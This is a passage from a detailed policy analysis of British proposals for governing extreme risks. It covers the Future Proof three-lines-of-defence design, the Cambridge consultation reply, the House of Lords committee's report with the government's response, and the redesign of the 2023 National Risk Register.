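The third line was a National Extreme Risks Institute outside government. Its 13 staff, including six subject experts, would produce their own assessments of extreme risks, red-team departments' plans and publish a report alongside each NSRA and each spending review. They would also look for risks that no minister clearly owned. The idea of an independent second opinion came from Switzerland. The institute would answer to Parliament, and its experts would have security clearance. Ideally, an endowment would fund it, so that a government could not close it to save money.

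Ord and colleagues added an oversight committee to bring the three lines together. The Chief Risk Officer would report to its chair as well as to a senior civil servant, much as a company's risk officer reports to the chief executive and to a committee of the board. They suggested either a parliamentarian or the head of the institute could chair the committee.

A parliamentarian would be a better choice to chair the committee than the head of the institute. The Chief Risk Officer was already supposed to carry out the institute's recommendations. If the institute's head also chaired the committee, the auditor would be instructing the officer and then judging the results, so the third line would no longer be independent of the second.

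### The electricity grid, line by line

The authors use the power grid as their example of a risk for the first line of defence. In Ord's costings, two officials would be responsible for it. One would head the unit, and the other would deal with the rest of the department and the Chief Risk Officer. They would cover severe weather, solar storms, cyberattacks and electromagnetic pulses from weapons.

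Their first job would be a full study of how to make the grid more resilient. The proposal already suggested three measures: planning standards that energy companies would accept, a network of small local grids on government sites that could run through a long blackout, and a low-power wireless network that would let engineers reach essential equipment after an attack had disabled the normal connections.

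In the second line, the Chief Risk Officer would make one minister, presumably the business secretary, responsible for the grid. One official in the office would follow the unit's work while also covering all international policy. The office would check the department's plan and assess the grid's vulnerability. Since a blackout can spread within minutes, a plan that depended on days of warning should fail the check.

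The institute's single grid expert would then look for weaknesses that the department and the office had both missed, and send recommendations to the Chief Risk Officer. If the officer and the department disagreed, the officer could take the matter to the oversight committee.

In total, three people would work on the grid full-time and a fourth part-time. That might be enough to find out whether a plan is any good, but it isn't enough to build anything. Ord gave no cost for the work that would follow the study and left the new unit to calculate it.

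The grid is also an easy case, because it had an obvious department. The design would help more with an engineered pathogen, which had no obvious department, because the institute would report that the risk had no clear owner and the Chief Risk Officer could then assign one.

### The silo objection

Ord and colleagues themselves raised the objection that such a structure might become a silo, a separate institution for extreme risks that the rest of government ignores. They replied that the main problem was accountability, and coordination came second. Without a Chief Risk Officer, nobody has sole responsibility for risk, so more urgent matters take priority, and without the three lines, nobody makes the owners of risks do their job. The oversight committee would handle coordination.

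This is a good reason to accept the danger of a silo, but it doesn't show that the danger is small. Other officials in a department could easily decide that extreme risks are now the unit's business and stop thinking about them. Ord's staffing plan suggests that he saw this difficulty. Of the 24 posts in the first line, eight are heads of unit, twelve are for coordination with the Chief Risk Officer, the wider department or outside scientists, and only four are for particular projects. The units would have spent much of their time keeping in touch with everybody else, which should make them less isolated but leaves few people for projects.

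The authors also offered a lighter option: giving the third line to the National Audit Office, Parliament's independent auditor of public spending. They thought this would preserve the audit but lose the institute's expertise. The option looks stronger than they suggested. The National Audit Office already has the independence and the link to Parliament that a new institute would have to establish, and it could hire experts. By Ord's figures, the institute's six experts would cost about £474,000 a year, less than half its budget. The auditors would find it harder to do the other half of the institute's job, producing a rival assessment of the risks themselves.

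### What £8.3 million would buy

Future Proof estimates that the whole reform would cost £8.3 million a year and a red team a further £800,000. In Ord's working paper, the larger figure consists of £4.12 million for the three lines and £4.14 million for a fund that would let the Chief Risk Officer start carrying out recommendations. Experts on AI, biosecurity and defence had already worked out how to spend the fund.

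The fund includes £788,000 for a red team of six with a budget for contractors, so adding the two published figures together counts the red team twice. Ord described the team as a cyber security team that would rehearse events such as a long loss of internet access. Ord and colleagues added the release of a virus to its scenarios. The fund also includes £538,000 for a new authority on the safety of military software, which *Future Proof* prices at £5 million without explaining the difference. The fund has no money for the institute's endowment, which would need to be about £25 million to cover the institute's running costs if it paid out 4% a year.

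The reforms would cost very little compared with the disasters they are meant to prevent. The paper cited an estimate by the Institute for Government, a think tank, that Covid-19 had cost Britain £339 billion in 2020, based on the rise in the government's forecast deficit. At that cost, spending £8.3 million a year would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of a similar disaster by about 1 in 41,000. If such disasters come once in fifty years on average, the reforms would have to prevent roughly one in 800 of them to break even.

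The calculation understates the cost of reducing the risks, though, because the £8.3 million pays mostly for people who assess, check and advise. A department that accepted their advice would also have to pay for stockpiles, laboratories or a stronger grid. The case for the spending depends on governments acting on what they learn, but the 2020 interviews with civil servants suggested that governments often don't.

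Ord had also told the Lords that philanthropists might contribute about £5 million and that about twenty experts were interested in working in the new bodies. This made the plan more practical, but it also means the people who proposed the institute came from the small field that would have staffed it.

The authors also recommended changing how the Treasury discounts future costs and benefits. The current rate is 3.5% a year, so preventing £1 billion of damage in thirty years counts as about £356 million today. Part of the rate reflects a simple preference for having things sooner, and the authors wanted to set that part to zero. They also argued that the formula does not work for major disasters. Discounting partly assumes that people will be richer later, so that a pound will matter less to them, but a big enough catastrophe would make them poorer.

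### The Cambridge reply to the resilience consultation

In July 2021 the Cabinet Office asked the public for views on its promised resilience strategy. Eight researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replied in September with *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk* (Maas, Cooke et al., 2021). They were glad that the consultation paper mentioned existential risks at all, but they objected to what officials had written about them. The Cabinet Office thought it might "not be practicable" for the government to plan for existential risks that are statistically unlikely. It expected academic centres in Cambridge and Oxford to monitor these risks and say if they became more likely.

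The Cambridge researchers called this position untenable and gave three arguments against it. First, planning can be worthwhile even for very unlikely events. The American and European space agencies prepare for a large asteroid strike, though the chance of one this century may be one in a million. Second, some dangers are unlikely in any one year but not over a lifetime. The researchers cited a model in which the chance of nuclear war may be as high as 1.17% a year, which would give a child born in 2021 a nearly 60% chance of seeing one in their lifetime. Third, some familiar problems have a small chance of becoming far worse than expected. For example, climate research estimated a 10% chance of more than 6°C of warming by 2100 under one level of greenhouse gases.

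The second argument proves less than it seems to, because the Cabinet Office had written about existential risks, and most nuclear wars would probably not be existential catastrophes. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 over a century. The 60% figure does support planning for global catastrophes, which the Cambridge researchers also wanted.

They also conceded part of the government's case by accepting that a few risks, such as a nearby exploding star, may be too rare to plan for. Hilton had never said where a register should stop, and this concession at least gives an example of a risk it might leave out.

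Maas and colleagues then asked for the consultation paper's glossary to define global catastrophic and existential risk separately, and for any government risk assessment to keep both "in scope". The glossary defined only "catastrophic risk", with severe flooding as one of its examples. They suggested that officials could classify such risks by the essential systems they would damage, how the damage would spread and which precautions would have to fail. This would make the lack of precedents less of a problem. For example, a huge volcanic eruption and a nuclear war could both darken the sky and ruin harvests, and a planner can study the food supply without knowing how likely either event is.

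They also asked what the government would do if a university told it that an existential risk had become more likely. The question was fair, since the consultation paper set out a role for the academics without specifying who in government would listen to them.

The submission was much more modest about institutions than *Future Proof*. The researchers backed the report's requests for a single biosecurity body, government tracking of AI and a dedicated red team. They also backed the Chief Risk Officer, but only as something the government "could" set up, and in an answer about encouraging other countries. Asked whether central and local government divided their responsibilities correctly, they answered yes and wrote about who should monitor AI. They did not adopt the three-lines model or propose the institute.

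Unlike *Future Proof*, the Cambridge submission called for citizens' assemblies to help decide which risks matter most, argued that global injustice makes catastrophes more likely and harder to prevent, and warned against giving ministers wider emergency powers without more democratic oversight.

### The joint paper of February 2022

Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk later published a short companion paper, *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy* (2022), which Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer signed on behalf of their three organisations. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh ran the Cambridge centre and had also worked on the September submission. The Lords committee had published its own report by then, and the paper cites it in support.

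They returned to the full three-lines design, with the institute and the oversight committee, and insisted that a different body should run each line, but they dropped the eight new units. Departments would manage extreme risks themselves, with extra support and expertise "in some cases". This made the proposal cheaper and easier to accept, but it removed the only people whose whole job would have been to reduce a particular risk. Internationally, they proposed annual meetings of chief risk officers and light arrangements among members of the United Nations, which might lead to a treaty.

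The three organisations also asked the government to extend the NSRA's two-year horizon. Hilton and his co-authors had complained about the horizon since 2020, but the request had only been implicit in the earlier packages.

| | Ord and colleagues, June 2021 | Maas and colleagues, September 2021 | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk companion paper, February 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate category | None; "appropriate focus" within the NSRA | Separate definitions in the strategy; both kinds of risk "in scope" | None; extreme risks "front and centre" of the strategy |
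| Horizon | Complaint about missing future risks; no number of years | A strategy that looks beyond 2030; no NSRA horizon | "Well beyond two years" |
| Likelihood threshold | Complaint about missing unlikely risks; no new threshold | More weight on vulnerability; no new threshold | No new threshold |
| AI | Progress tracking, technical staff, safety research, computing power | The same, with more on monitoring and audits | Progress tracking and technical staff |
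| Biotechnology | One responsible body, DNA screening | One responsible body, an updated biosecurity strategy | A National Centre for Biosecurity |
| Institutions | All three lines and an oversight committee | A Chief Risk Officer and office | All three lines and an oversight committee, without the eight units |
| Money | £8.3 million a year for the main reform | Two figures repeated from *Future Proof* | No figures of its own |

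None of the three documents asks for a separate section on extreme risks in the register. The Cambridge researchers came closest, but their definitions were for the strategy's glossary, and a government could print those without assessing any new risks. The institute proposed in *Future Proof* would have partly filled this gap, because its report alongside each NSRA would have been a second list that included extreme risks. If the government rejected the institute, no other request in the package would produce such a list.

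If Ord's estimates are roughly right, the missing likelihood threshold matters less for AI and engineered pandemics than for the rarest natural disasters. The time horizon matters more, and "well beyond two years" is vague enough that officials could extend it to five years and say they had complied. A technology that might become lethal in eight years would then fall outside the horizon for three more years instead of six. If defences against it take six years to build and work started only once it came within the horizon, they would still be a year late.

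## The House of Lords inquiry and the government's reply, 2020 to 2023

The researchers' case reached Parliament partly through Martin Rees, co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In a House of Lords debate in January 2023, Lord Arbuthnot recalled that Britain's poor preparation for Covid-19 had led Rees to suggest a special committee on how the country assesses and plans for risks. The Lords appointed the Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee in October 2020, with Arbuthnot as chair. Its twelve members included Rees and two former defence secretaries, Lord Browne and Lord Robertson.

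The House of Lords committee received 99 written submissions and heard 85 witnesses over seven months. In separate submissions, Hilton asked for more weight on vulnerability and for independent checks on departments, and Ord asked for the three lines of defence, with a Deputy National Security Adviser in charge of extreme risks. The Cambridge centre's evidence supported horizon scanning and similar ways of studying the long-term future, and the committee cited it among several sources in favour of these methods. Simon Beard, who managed the centre's academic programmes, warned the peers in person about the "hype" around such methods and said they work only when the process is transparent and open to challenge and includes a diverse group of people.

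Piers Millett and Cassidy Nelson, biosecurity specialists from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, also gave evidence. Millett said that senior policymakers had reacted with "incredulity" to the idea that a disease could still infect tens of millions of people and kill millions.

These researchers were a small minority of the witnesses. The committee also heard from insurers, engineers, soldiers, local emergency planners and the novelist Robert Harris, and many of them had the same complaints. The peers may well have taken an idea from somebody else even where their final report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, agrees with the researchers.

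### Two years, five years or fifteen

Roger Hargreaves had defended the NSRA's two-year horizon as more precise. He told the committee that over a longer period, officials become less certain which way a risk is heading.

Patrick Vallance, then the government's Chief Scientific Adviser, disagreed. "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer," he told the committee. Vallance reviewed the NSRA before ministers approved it, so the disagreement was between two senior officials as well as between the government and its critics.

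They were partly talking about different things. Suppose a danger has a 1% chance of happening this year, and officials can't tell whether that chance will stay the same or grow by a fifth every year. Over two years the total chance is 2.0% if it stays the same and 2.2% if it grows, so the uncertainty hardly matters. Over fifteen years the totals are 14% and 53%. Hargreaves was right that the short forecast is more reliable, but that is only because two years is too short for the growth to show. A minister deciding whether to start a ten-year building programme needs to know about the growth, so even a range as wide as 14% to 53% is more useful to them than an exact figure for the next two years.

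Other witnesses worried about how fast risks change. A programme at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, wanted officials to assess the "velocity" of each risk, meaning how quickly it could go from unlikely to likely. Several organisations wanted a "live" assessment that officials would update continuously. Gideon Henderson, the environment department's chief scientist, agreed but wanted to keep a regular deadline, because without one nobody would have to stop and draw conclusions.

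The committee found that the two-year horizon led officials to underestimate both unlikely risks and chronic ones, the slow problems that do their damage over years. It made three recommendations about time:

- The NSRA should look five years ahead.
- Officials should reassess every risk annually, and fast-changing risks more often.
- Chronic risks, low-likelihood risks, risks with unpredictable timing and the most significant risks should also have a fifteen-year assessment.

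The fifteen-year period was more specific than anything the researchers had asked for, including their later "well beyond two years". If a technology might become lethal in eight years and defences would take six years to prepare, a fifteen-year assessment would include the danger from the start, leaving two years before work on the defences had to begin.

However, a risk had to be in the NSRA before it could have a fifteen-year assessment. In its 30 recommendations, the committee did not ask the government to lower or abolish the threshold of 1 in 100,000 a year. A catastrophe that officials had excluded as too unlikely would still be excluded, even though the committee wanted officials to look further ahead at "low-likelihood risks".

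### What the likelihood scores can bear

The committee was harsher about the scores. It said that the assessment had "a bias against low likelihood-high impact risks" and that nobody could accurately quantify the likelihood of many of its risks. The matrix might therefore give ministers a "false sense of confidence".

In the 2019 NSRA, each extra point for likelihood meant a risk was ten times more likely. The committee noted that uncertainty about a risk's likelihood could also be a factor of ten or more, especially for attacks, where there are few statistics. A mark that showed this uncertainty would cover at least two rows of the matrix. Vallance added that officials calculate the likelihood of attacks and accidents in different ways, which could skew both planning and funding. He advised ministers not to take their priorities directly from the matrix.

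Arbuthnot later gave the peers an example of what he thought was bad reasoning about likelihood. He said that until about ten years before the debate, officials had treated a solar storm like that of 1859 as a once-in-100-years event. There hadn't been one for over a century, so they changed it to once in 200 years, which he called odd. The officials had a better case than he allowed, because the long quiet period is some evidence for the lower rate, though not much. The chance of going 150 years without such a storm is about 22% if they come once a century on average, and about 47% if they come once in two centuries. The change also hardly matters for planning, because halving a likelihood moves it by less than a third of a point on a scale where each point is a factor of ten.

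John Beddington, the former Chief Scientific Adviser who had convened the Blackett panel, told the committee that averaging the impact scores for different kinds of harm was not meaningful. For example, if there were five kinds, a disaster that scored 5 for deaths and 1 for everything else would average 1.8, while one that scored 2 for everything would average 2. The matrix would then rank the mass-casualty event below the milder one. Beddington wanted officials to show the effects separately.

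The committee kept the matrix but asked for a second one plotting impact against vulnerability. Hilton and *Future Proof* had asked for much the same thing. The committee also wanted several scenarios for any risk that could take different forms, as three past and present Chief Scientific Advisers had suggested. A disease entry could then have included both a contained and an uncontained outbreak.

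### General resilience and particular dangers

Up to this point the committee mostly agreed with the researchers, but it differed from them on what a government should do about dangers it cannot predict. The researchers wanted officials to identify the worst threats and give each one an owner. The committee thought the system should move away from "attempting to forecast and mitigate discrete risks" and towards general resilience, the ability to cope with a shock whatever its cause.

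One argument for this is that preparing for a specific danger can leave a country worse prepared for others. Tim Watson, a cyber security professor at Warwick, told the committee that listing particular dangers is useful, but that people who optimise for them often damage general resilience. Oliver Letwin, the former minister for resilience, thought the government's "monomaniacal attention" to pandemic flu had left the country worse prepared for Covid-19.

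Another argument is that different disasters have similar consequences. Lord Mair, an engineer on the committee, described the aftermath of a storm that flooded Lancaster in 2015. About 61,000 properties lost electricity, and the situation took six days to return to normal. Phones and the internet failed too, so people who could not reach a doctor or a pharmacy went to the hospital's emergency department. The hospital had generators and fourteen days of fuel, but the nursing homes had no generators. A cyberattack or a solar storm that cut off the power would have caused much the same problems, and generators in nursing homes would help in all three cases.

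Viscount Thurso, another member, supported the argument in the debate by listing three extreme events since 2000: the financial crisis, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. He expected three more in the next twenty years and was sure they would not be the ones people predicted. But a pandemic had been at the top of the register, as he acknowledged, although officials had got its details wrong. His examples are a good reason to distrust detailed predictions, but they don't show that predicting a pandemic was useless.

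The best reply on the researchers' side is that general resilience is mostly about coping and recovering, which is impossible after extinction. Some catastrophes have to be prevented, and prevention is usually specific to the danger. Screening DNA orders, for example, may stop somebody from making a pathogen, but it does nothing about floods. The committee partly accepted this. It asked the government to renew the 2018 Biological Security Strategy, which the committee said had never been fully implemented. It also wanted "a smaller list of very high-consequence risks" added to the NSRA's main section on common consequences. Of all the proposals so far, this came closest to giving extreme risks a separate place in the assessment.

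General resilience also depends on forecasts more than the committee suggested. Generic plans rely on planning assumptions, which give the greatest plausible scale and duration of each consequence shared by risks in the NSRA. If officials leave the largest disasters out of the NSRA, the assumptions will be too mild. Lancaster's hospital had more than enough fuel for a six-day power cut, but the committee's report says that a severe solar storm could damage transformers that take weeks or months to repair. Both events would cut the power, but only someone who has studied solar storms would know to store more fuel.

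A government that relied only on general resilience would miss chances to prevent a catastrophe, and might prepare for shocks that are far too small. But if it planned only for a list of separate risks, it would miss any risk not on the list and the ways one failure can cause another. For example, Jim Hall, an infrastructure specialist at Oxford, told the committee that only 15% of homes are at risk of flooding, but 60% depend on infrastructure that is.

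The two camps overlapped somewhat. The Cambridge researchers had suggested classifying catastrophes by the systems they would damage, and Rees, who had endorsed the committee's position, told the Lords in 2023 that the country needed "a more rigorous assessment of what scenarios are most probable". He argued that officials with a limited budget have to know which precautions to take first, a choice that general resilience alone does little to help them make.

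### The committee's office and the researchers' three lines

Like the researchers, the committee wanted a Government Chief Risk Officer, who would head an Office for Preparedness and Resilience outside the departments. The office would set standards of preparation, audit departments against them, publish its own analysis of the country's readiness and commission research. It would also have a standing council of outside experts and a digital library of lessons from past emergencies and exercises. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat would still produce the NSRA.

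*Future Proof* had divided this work between the Chief Risk Officer's staff and a separate institute. The committee's single office would have been simpler to set up and could have dealt with floods and power cuts as well as extreme risks. But the same people would have written the standards and audited against them. If they had decided that a department needed to prepare only for a SARS-sized outbreak, they would have passed a plan that did only that. The expert council might have objected, but as part of the office it would have been in a weaker position than an outside auditor.

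The committee also left out two functions that mattered for extreme risks. It did not explicitly give its proposed Chief Risk Officer the power to assign an unowned risk to a minister, and it did not propose that an outside body publish a rival assessment of extreme risks alongside the NSRA. Instead, it proposed that working groups from several departments handle the most significant risks that crossed their boundaries.

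Letwin had advised the peers against relying on a new minister or ministry, because neither would have the rank to make a Chancellor spend money on "something that is not happening" rather than on something that is. He wanted an independent body with statutory powers that would report every year on whether the government had acted on its advice. The committee asked for a "non-departmental body" but did not say that it should be statutory. It also wanted ministers to sign off the annual audit reports before Parliament debated them. This might have made ministers take responsibility for the findings, but it would also have given them a chance to soften the criticism.

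The committee recommended a spending target for resilience, based on the capabilities that the new office said the country needed. This addressed a weakness in *Future Proof*, whose £8.3 million a year would have paid mostly for people to assess and advise. The committee gave no figure for either the target or the office.

### The reply of March 2022

The Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), published on 17 March, answered all 30 recommendations. The government turned down only two requests, neither specific to extreme risks. One would have required operators of critical infrastructure to publish audited plans for staying in business during a crisis, and the other would have paid volunteers for missed days of work.

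The government accepted only nine of the committee's recommendations outright. It agreed with another eighteen "in principle" or in similar words, which left it free to do something else or to decide later. The table shows the recommendations closest to the researchers' own proposals. The grades are mostly for promises, since little had happened by then.

| Subject | The committee's request | The government's answer in March 2022 | Grade |
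|---|---|---|---|
| Chief Risk Officer | An independent office under a Chief Risk Officer | "Further consideration" after two other reviews | Unanswered |
| Horizon | Five years | Up to five years where appropriate, but not for malicious risks | Adopted in part |
| Longer view | Fifteen-year assessments of some risks | None | Unanswered |
| Vulnerability | A second matrix, of impact against vulnerability | A clearer account of how the existing method allows for vulnerability; more to be considered | Adopted in part |
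| Scenarios | Several for a risk that could take different forms | Yes, where they would reduce uncertainty and the response would differ | Adopted |
| Most severe risks | A short list of very high-consequence risks | No direct answer | Unanswered |
| Outside challenge | A standing expert council | A "semi-independent" review of the method and a forum for discussion | Replaced by something else |
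| Biosecurity | A renewed strategy with a published implementation plan | A new strategy in 2022; nothing on the plan | Adopted in part |
| Spending | A target for spending on resilience | More work in the coming resilience strategy | Unanswered |

The Cabinet Office limited the assessment of malicious risks to two years because, it said, the uncertainty beyond that becomes "unacceptably high". This is reasonable for the intentions of a terrorist group, which may not exist in five years. It is less convincing for capabilities, because officials can study whether a technology is getting cheaper and easier to use without knowing who will misuse it. The shorter period matters a great deal for extreme risks. Officials could assess the accidental escape of a pathogen from a laboratory over five years, but the deliberate release of the same pathogen over only two. *Future Proof* had raised concerns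 about both kinds of release.

The government worried that a Chief Risk Officer might weaken the accountability of the people who already managed the risks. Under the committee's design, the officer would mainly set standards and audit, so the objection is weaker than it would be against an officer who shared departments' decisions, where it would be fair. At the time, the Civil Contingencies Secretariat had no power to audit departments' plans formally. A health secretary was accountable for the pandemic plan in theory, but nobody at the centre of government could make the department open it for inspection.

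The government also wrote that it had "identified separately" many of the improvements through its own exercises and other reports, such as one by the National Audit Office. It had announced a review of the NSRA's method in March 2021, nine months before the committee reported, and had asked the Royal Academy of Engineering for advice. The reply doesn't name the Cambridge centre, the Oxford institute or the Centre for Long-Term Resilience.

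The record supports the claim on outside challenge, since Hargreaves had told the committee at its first hearing that this was "probably our highest priority for the next round". The claim is harder to accept on the time horizon, because Hargreaves had defended two years at the same hearing, and by March 2022 the government had moved to five for many risks. Officials had changed their minds, and any of the committee, the engineers, the researchers or Vallance, who was already inside the government, could have persuaded them. On vulnerability, the government said directly that it was responding to the committee and the engineers.

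The committee may also have had some influence before it published anything. Officials let the peers read one classified version of the NSRA in June 2021, and the committee then discussed possible amendments privately with two successive ministers. Some of the improvements the government said it had found separately could have come from those discussions, but no public record shows whether they did.

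### The debate of January 2023

The Lords debated the report on 12 January 2023, a few weeks after the government published its Resilience Framework, a plan for the years up to 2030. Most committee members were pleased with the progress but not satisfied. Arbuthnot called the framework "a good start" but found it "shy" about independent challenge. He also disliked its promise that the Treasury would "continue" to seek the best value for money, because he wanted the Treasury to change its approach.

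Robertson rejected the government's claim that it had already been working on the committee's ideas. He said that if officials knew about the faults, they had not told the inquiry, and that neither of the ministers responsible had shown the right degree of urgency. He is a good witness to what the committee heard, but officials may have known about problems they did not want to discuss with it.

Lord Berkeley, who had not been on the committee, was more suspicious of how often the government agreed in principle. He took its reply to mean "we'll talk about it a bit more and not do a great deal".

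The minister confirmed that the government had "not chosen to establish a new body". It had appointed a head of resilience and created a resilience directorate in the Cabinet Office, and it considered Parliament's existing committees the best way to hold departments to account. The government had chosen these arrangements instead of the proposed independent office under a Chief Risk Officer, on which it had previously given no answer. The head of resilience was a senior official but worked inside the government, and so could not provide the independent audit that both the committee and the researchers had wanted.

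Browne and Rees still wanted an independent body modelled on the Climate Change Committee, which Parliament set up by law to advise on emissions and report on progress. Rees said that the Lords committee had recommended a statutory body, though its wording did not go quite that far. Browne also passed on a request from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which had welcomed the framework, that Britain campaign for a multinational forum on resilience. The minister did not take up the request.

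Existential risk came up only briefly. One member said he had joined the committee hoping to work on the extreme and existential risks from new technologies such as AI, but had found a system that rarely covered more than the next two years. Rees wanted plans that covered perhaps twenty years, because the danger from engineered pandemics and large cyberattacks was growing every year.

Near the end, a peer interrupted the minister to ask whether the new method would look further than five years ahead. She agreed that "the main focus is on the next five years" and offered to discuss it with him another time. Thirteen months earlier, the committee had recommended fifteen-year assessments, and the government had still not accepted or rejected the recommendation.

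## The redesign of the British register, 2022 to 2023

In January 2021, while the Lords committee was still taking evidence, the Civil Contingencies Secretariat asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the method behind the 2019 NSRA. Joan Cordiner, a professor of process engineering at Sheffield, chaired a panel of twelve. Its members included the Ministry of Defence's chief scientific adviser on nuclear matters, the Met Office's head of civil contingencies, a bank director and Jim Hall, an infrastructure specialist who also spoke to the Lords. No member came from the three organisations behind most of the extreme-risk proposals.

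### The engineers' review

The panel consulted more than 130 people and organisations across central and local government. It also wrote 17 case studies of how others think about risk, including one on Shell, whose energy scenarios run to 2100, and then tested its ideas in workshops. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* reports that some of those consulted thought the NSRA compared "apples and oranges", and that local planners found the slow, chronic risks confusing. The panel thought a short time horizon may leave too little time to build defences, but that with a very long one nobody is sure whose job it is to act.

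The Academy made 13 recommendations, and six of them matter most for extreme risks:

- Keep the NSRA mainly for acute risks, and assess chronic ones in a separate but linked process.
- Write a range of scenarios for each risk.
- Set priorities by impact and preparedness, with less weight on likelihood.
- Review each risk as often as it needs, instead of reviewing all of them on one fixed cycle.
- Reconsider the NSRA's security classification, so that more outsiders can contribute.
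- Build the capacity to identify and assess emerging risks.

None of the 13 gives a horizon in years or mentions the likelihood threshold or the top of the impact scale. The closest thing to a precedent for a longer horizon is Scotland, which, according to an endnote, already assessed its risks over five years and reviewed them every two years.

The Academy's last recommendation was to pilot a different kind of assessment. Assessors would write several scenarios for a risk and estimate the damage each would do if nobody took precautions. Departments would then jointly judge their readiness for the consequences that many risks share, and the risk's owner would judge readiness for the rest. The result would go on a matrix of impact against preparedness. A risk should move across the matrix as preparations improve, so anyone could see whether its owner was making progress.

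Hilton and the Lords committee had asked for something similar. The Academy's version goes further in one respect, because it would cover any risk with a "non-zero likelihood", which leaves no threshold at all. Every catastrophe anybody can describe has some chance of happening, and Britain is badly prepared for nearly all of the worst ones, so the corner for high impact and low preparedness would soon fill with very unlikely events, such as exploding stars. Someone would have to use likelihood to reduce their number. The Academy accepted that likelihood remains useful for natural hazards, and for defences that a country can't expand quickly, but did not investigate how to include it. It also tested the approach only on flooding. Floods are common and well measured, so the test shows little about how well the method would work for risks whose likelihood is unknown.

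The Academy wrote that the government implemented many of its recommendations in the 2021–22 round of the NSRA. Later documents support this claim for the focus on acute risks, the extra scenarios and the use of outside experts, but not for likelihood, which officials still plot against impact.

### A directorate, a head of resilience and a yearly statement

Ministers had promised a national resilience strategy in 2021, but in December 2022 they published a Resilience Framework, with plans running to 2030. The UK Government (2022) said it had refocused its work on preventing and preparing for risks, instead of only dealing with the consequences of crises. The Cabinet Office had reorganised its staff that September. A new Resilience Directorate took on prevention and preparation, and a separate unit took on emergency response, so that a flood or a strike would be less likely to pull people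 away from long-term work.

The Head of Resilience leads the directorate. In its implementation update a year later, the UK Government (2023) described the job as driving "collaboration and coordination" among everyone who works on resilience. The researchers had wanted a Chief Risk Officer with far more power. Departments remained responsible for their own risks, and in August 2023 the government published a revised list of which department leads on what. A new ministerial committee on resilience, part of the National Security Council and chaired by the Deputy Prime Minister, oversaw the programme.

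The Centre for Long-Term Resilience thought the new post of Head of Resilience might still become the one it wanted. Its *Response to the UK Government’s National Resilience Framework* (2022) set two conditions. The Head of Resilience would need clear powers of oversight, and would have to report to both the chair of the ministerial committee and the chair of an independent resilience institute. The second condition was impossible to meet because the government did not create an institute.

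The government also promised Parliament an annual statement on risk and resilience. Lord Harris, who chairs the National Preparedness Commission, called this sensible but feared that it would become "formulaic". He wanted both Houses to debate it every year and a parliamentary committee to follow progress, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023). By September no statement had appeared, and he asked the government when it would, according to Parallel Parliament's *UK Government Resilience Framework Debate* (2023). Oliver Dowden, the Deputy Prime Minister, delivered it on 4 December, almost a year after the framework. The implementation update, published the same day, is the government's own list of its achievements, and an independent auditor might have chosen a different one.

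### Acute and chronic risks

Officials now define an acute risk as a discrete event that needs an emergency response, and a chronic risk as a continuing problem that wears down the economy, society or security. The 2019 NSRA included both. Roger Hargreaves told the Lords in 2020 that slow problems belonged to policy departments, and the Academy then recommended separating the two. The government still wrote in the framework's list of actions that the refreshed NSRA process would "look at chronic risks". But officials had left chronic risks out of the NSRA they finished that autumn, and in March 2023 the government announced a new process for assessing them.

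Officials had good practical reasons for dropping risks such as organised crime and drug-resistant infections. A reasonable worst case has to be an event with a beginning and an end, and organised crime has neither. A local fire service also can't do much about it. Officials dropped these risks despite their size. By the government's figures, drug-resistant infections kill 7,600 people a year in Britain, or 38,000 over the five years for which officials now assess most acute risks. A single event reaches the top of the impact scale at 1,001 deaths.

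The division between acute and chronic risks does not suit extreme risks, however, because it sorts risks by how fast they do damage, while the researchers wanted a category based on how much damage they could do. A volcanic eruption that ruined harvests across the world would be an acute risk, so officials would assess it over five years alongside rail accidents. A technology that became more dangerous every year and then caused a sudden disaster would belong in both processes, and each set of officials could reasonably expect the other to deal with it. In the 2023 register, officials wrote that artificial intelligence has both chronic and acute implications, and described it among the chronic risks.

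The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Response to the 'Integrated Review Refresh 2023'* (2023) made much the same objection in March. It noted that the government had dropped the 2021 review's reference to "low-probability, catastrophic-impact events", and argued that some extreme risks are acute and some are not improbable, so the chronic process would not cover them all.

By December 2023 officials had identified several chronic risks with help from academics and the government's scientific advisers, and promised more detail in 2024. The full public analysis came out in 2025.

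### The 2023 register

The Cabinet Office published the *National Risk Register* (2023) on 3 August. For the first time, officials based the public register directly on the classified National Security Risk Assessment, using the same structure and method, and withheld information only where they saw a specific security or commercial reason.

Officials listed 89 risks in the 2023 register, compared with 38 in 2020. Fewer of the dangers were new than the rise suggests, because officials split up many of the old entries. Animal diseases shared one entry in 2020, but four diseases had their own entries in 2023. Officials also removed the four entries on organised crime and drug-resistant infections, along with the other chronic risks. The 2023 register has no entry for a systemic financial crisis, whose 2020 scenario Hilton had found far too mild.

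The impact score combines seven kinds of harm, from deaths to damage to Britain's foreign relations. The table gives the likelihood bands and two of the impact measures.

| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
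| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The likelihood percentages and the death bands are the same as in 2020, but the percentages now cover a longer period. In 2020 they gave the chance of the scenario happening in the next year, whereas in 2023 they give the chance over the next five years for accidents and natural hazards and the next two for attacks. Officials explained that they could assess non-malicious risks "with confidence" over the longer period.

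For attacks, assessors weigh the attacker's intent and capability and the target's vulnerability, then turn these into a percentage using a scale that intelligence analysts use. The lowest phrase on that scale, "remote chance", covers 0 to 5%. That range includes three of the register's five scores, so assessors can't tell from the phrase alone whether one of the rarest attacks should score 1 or 3.

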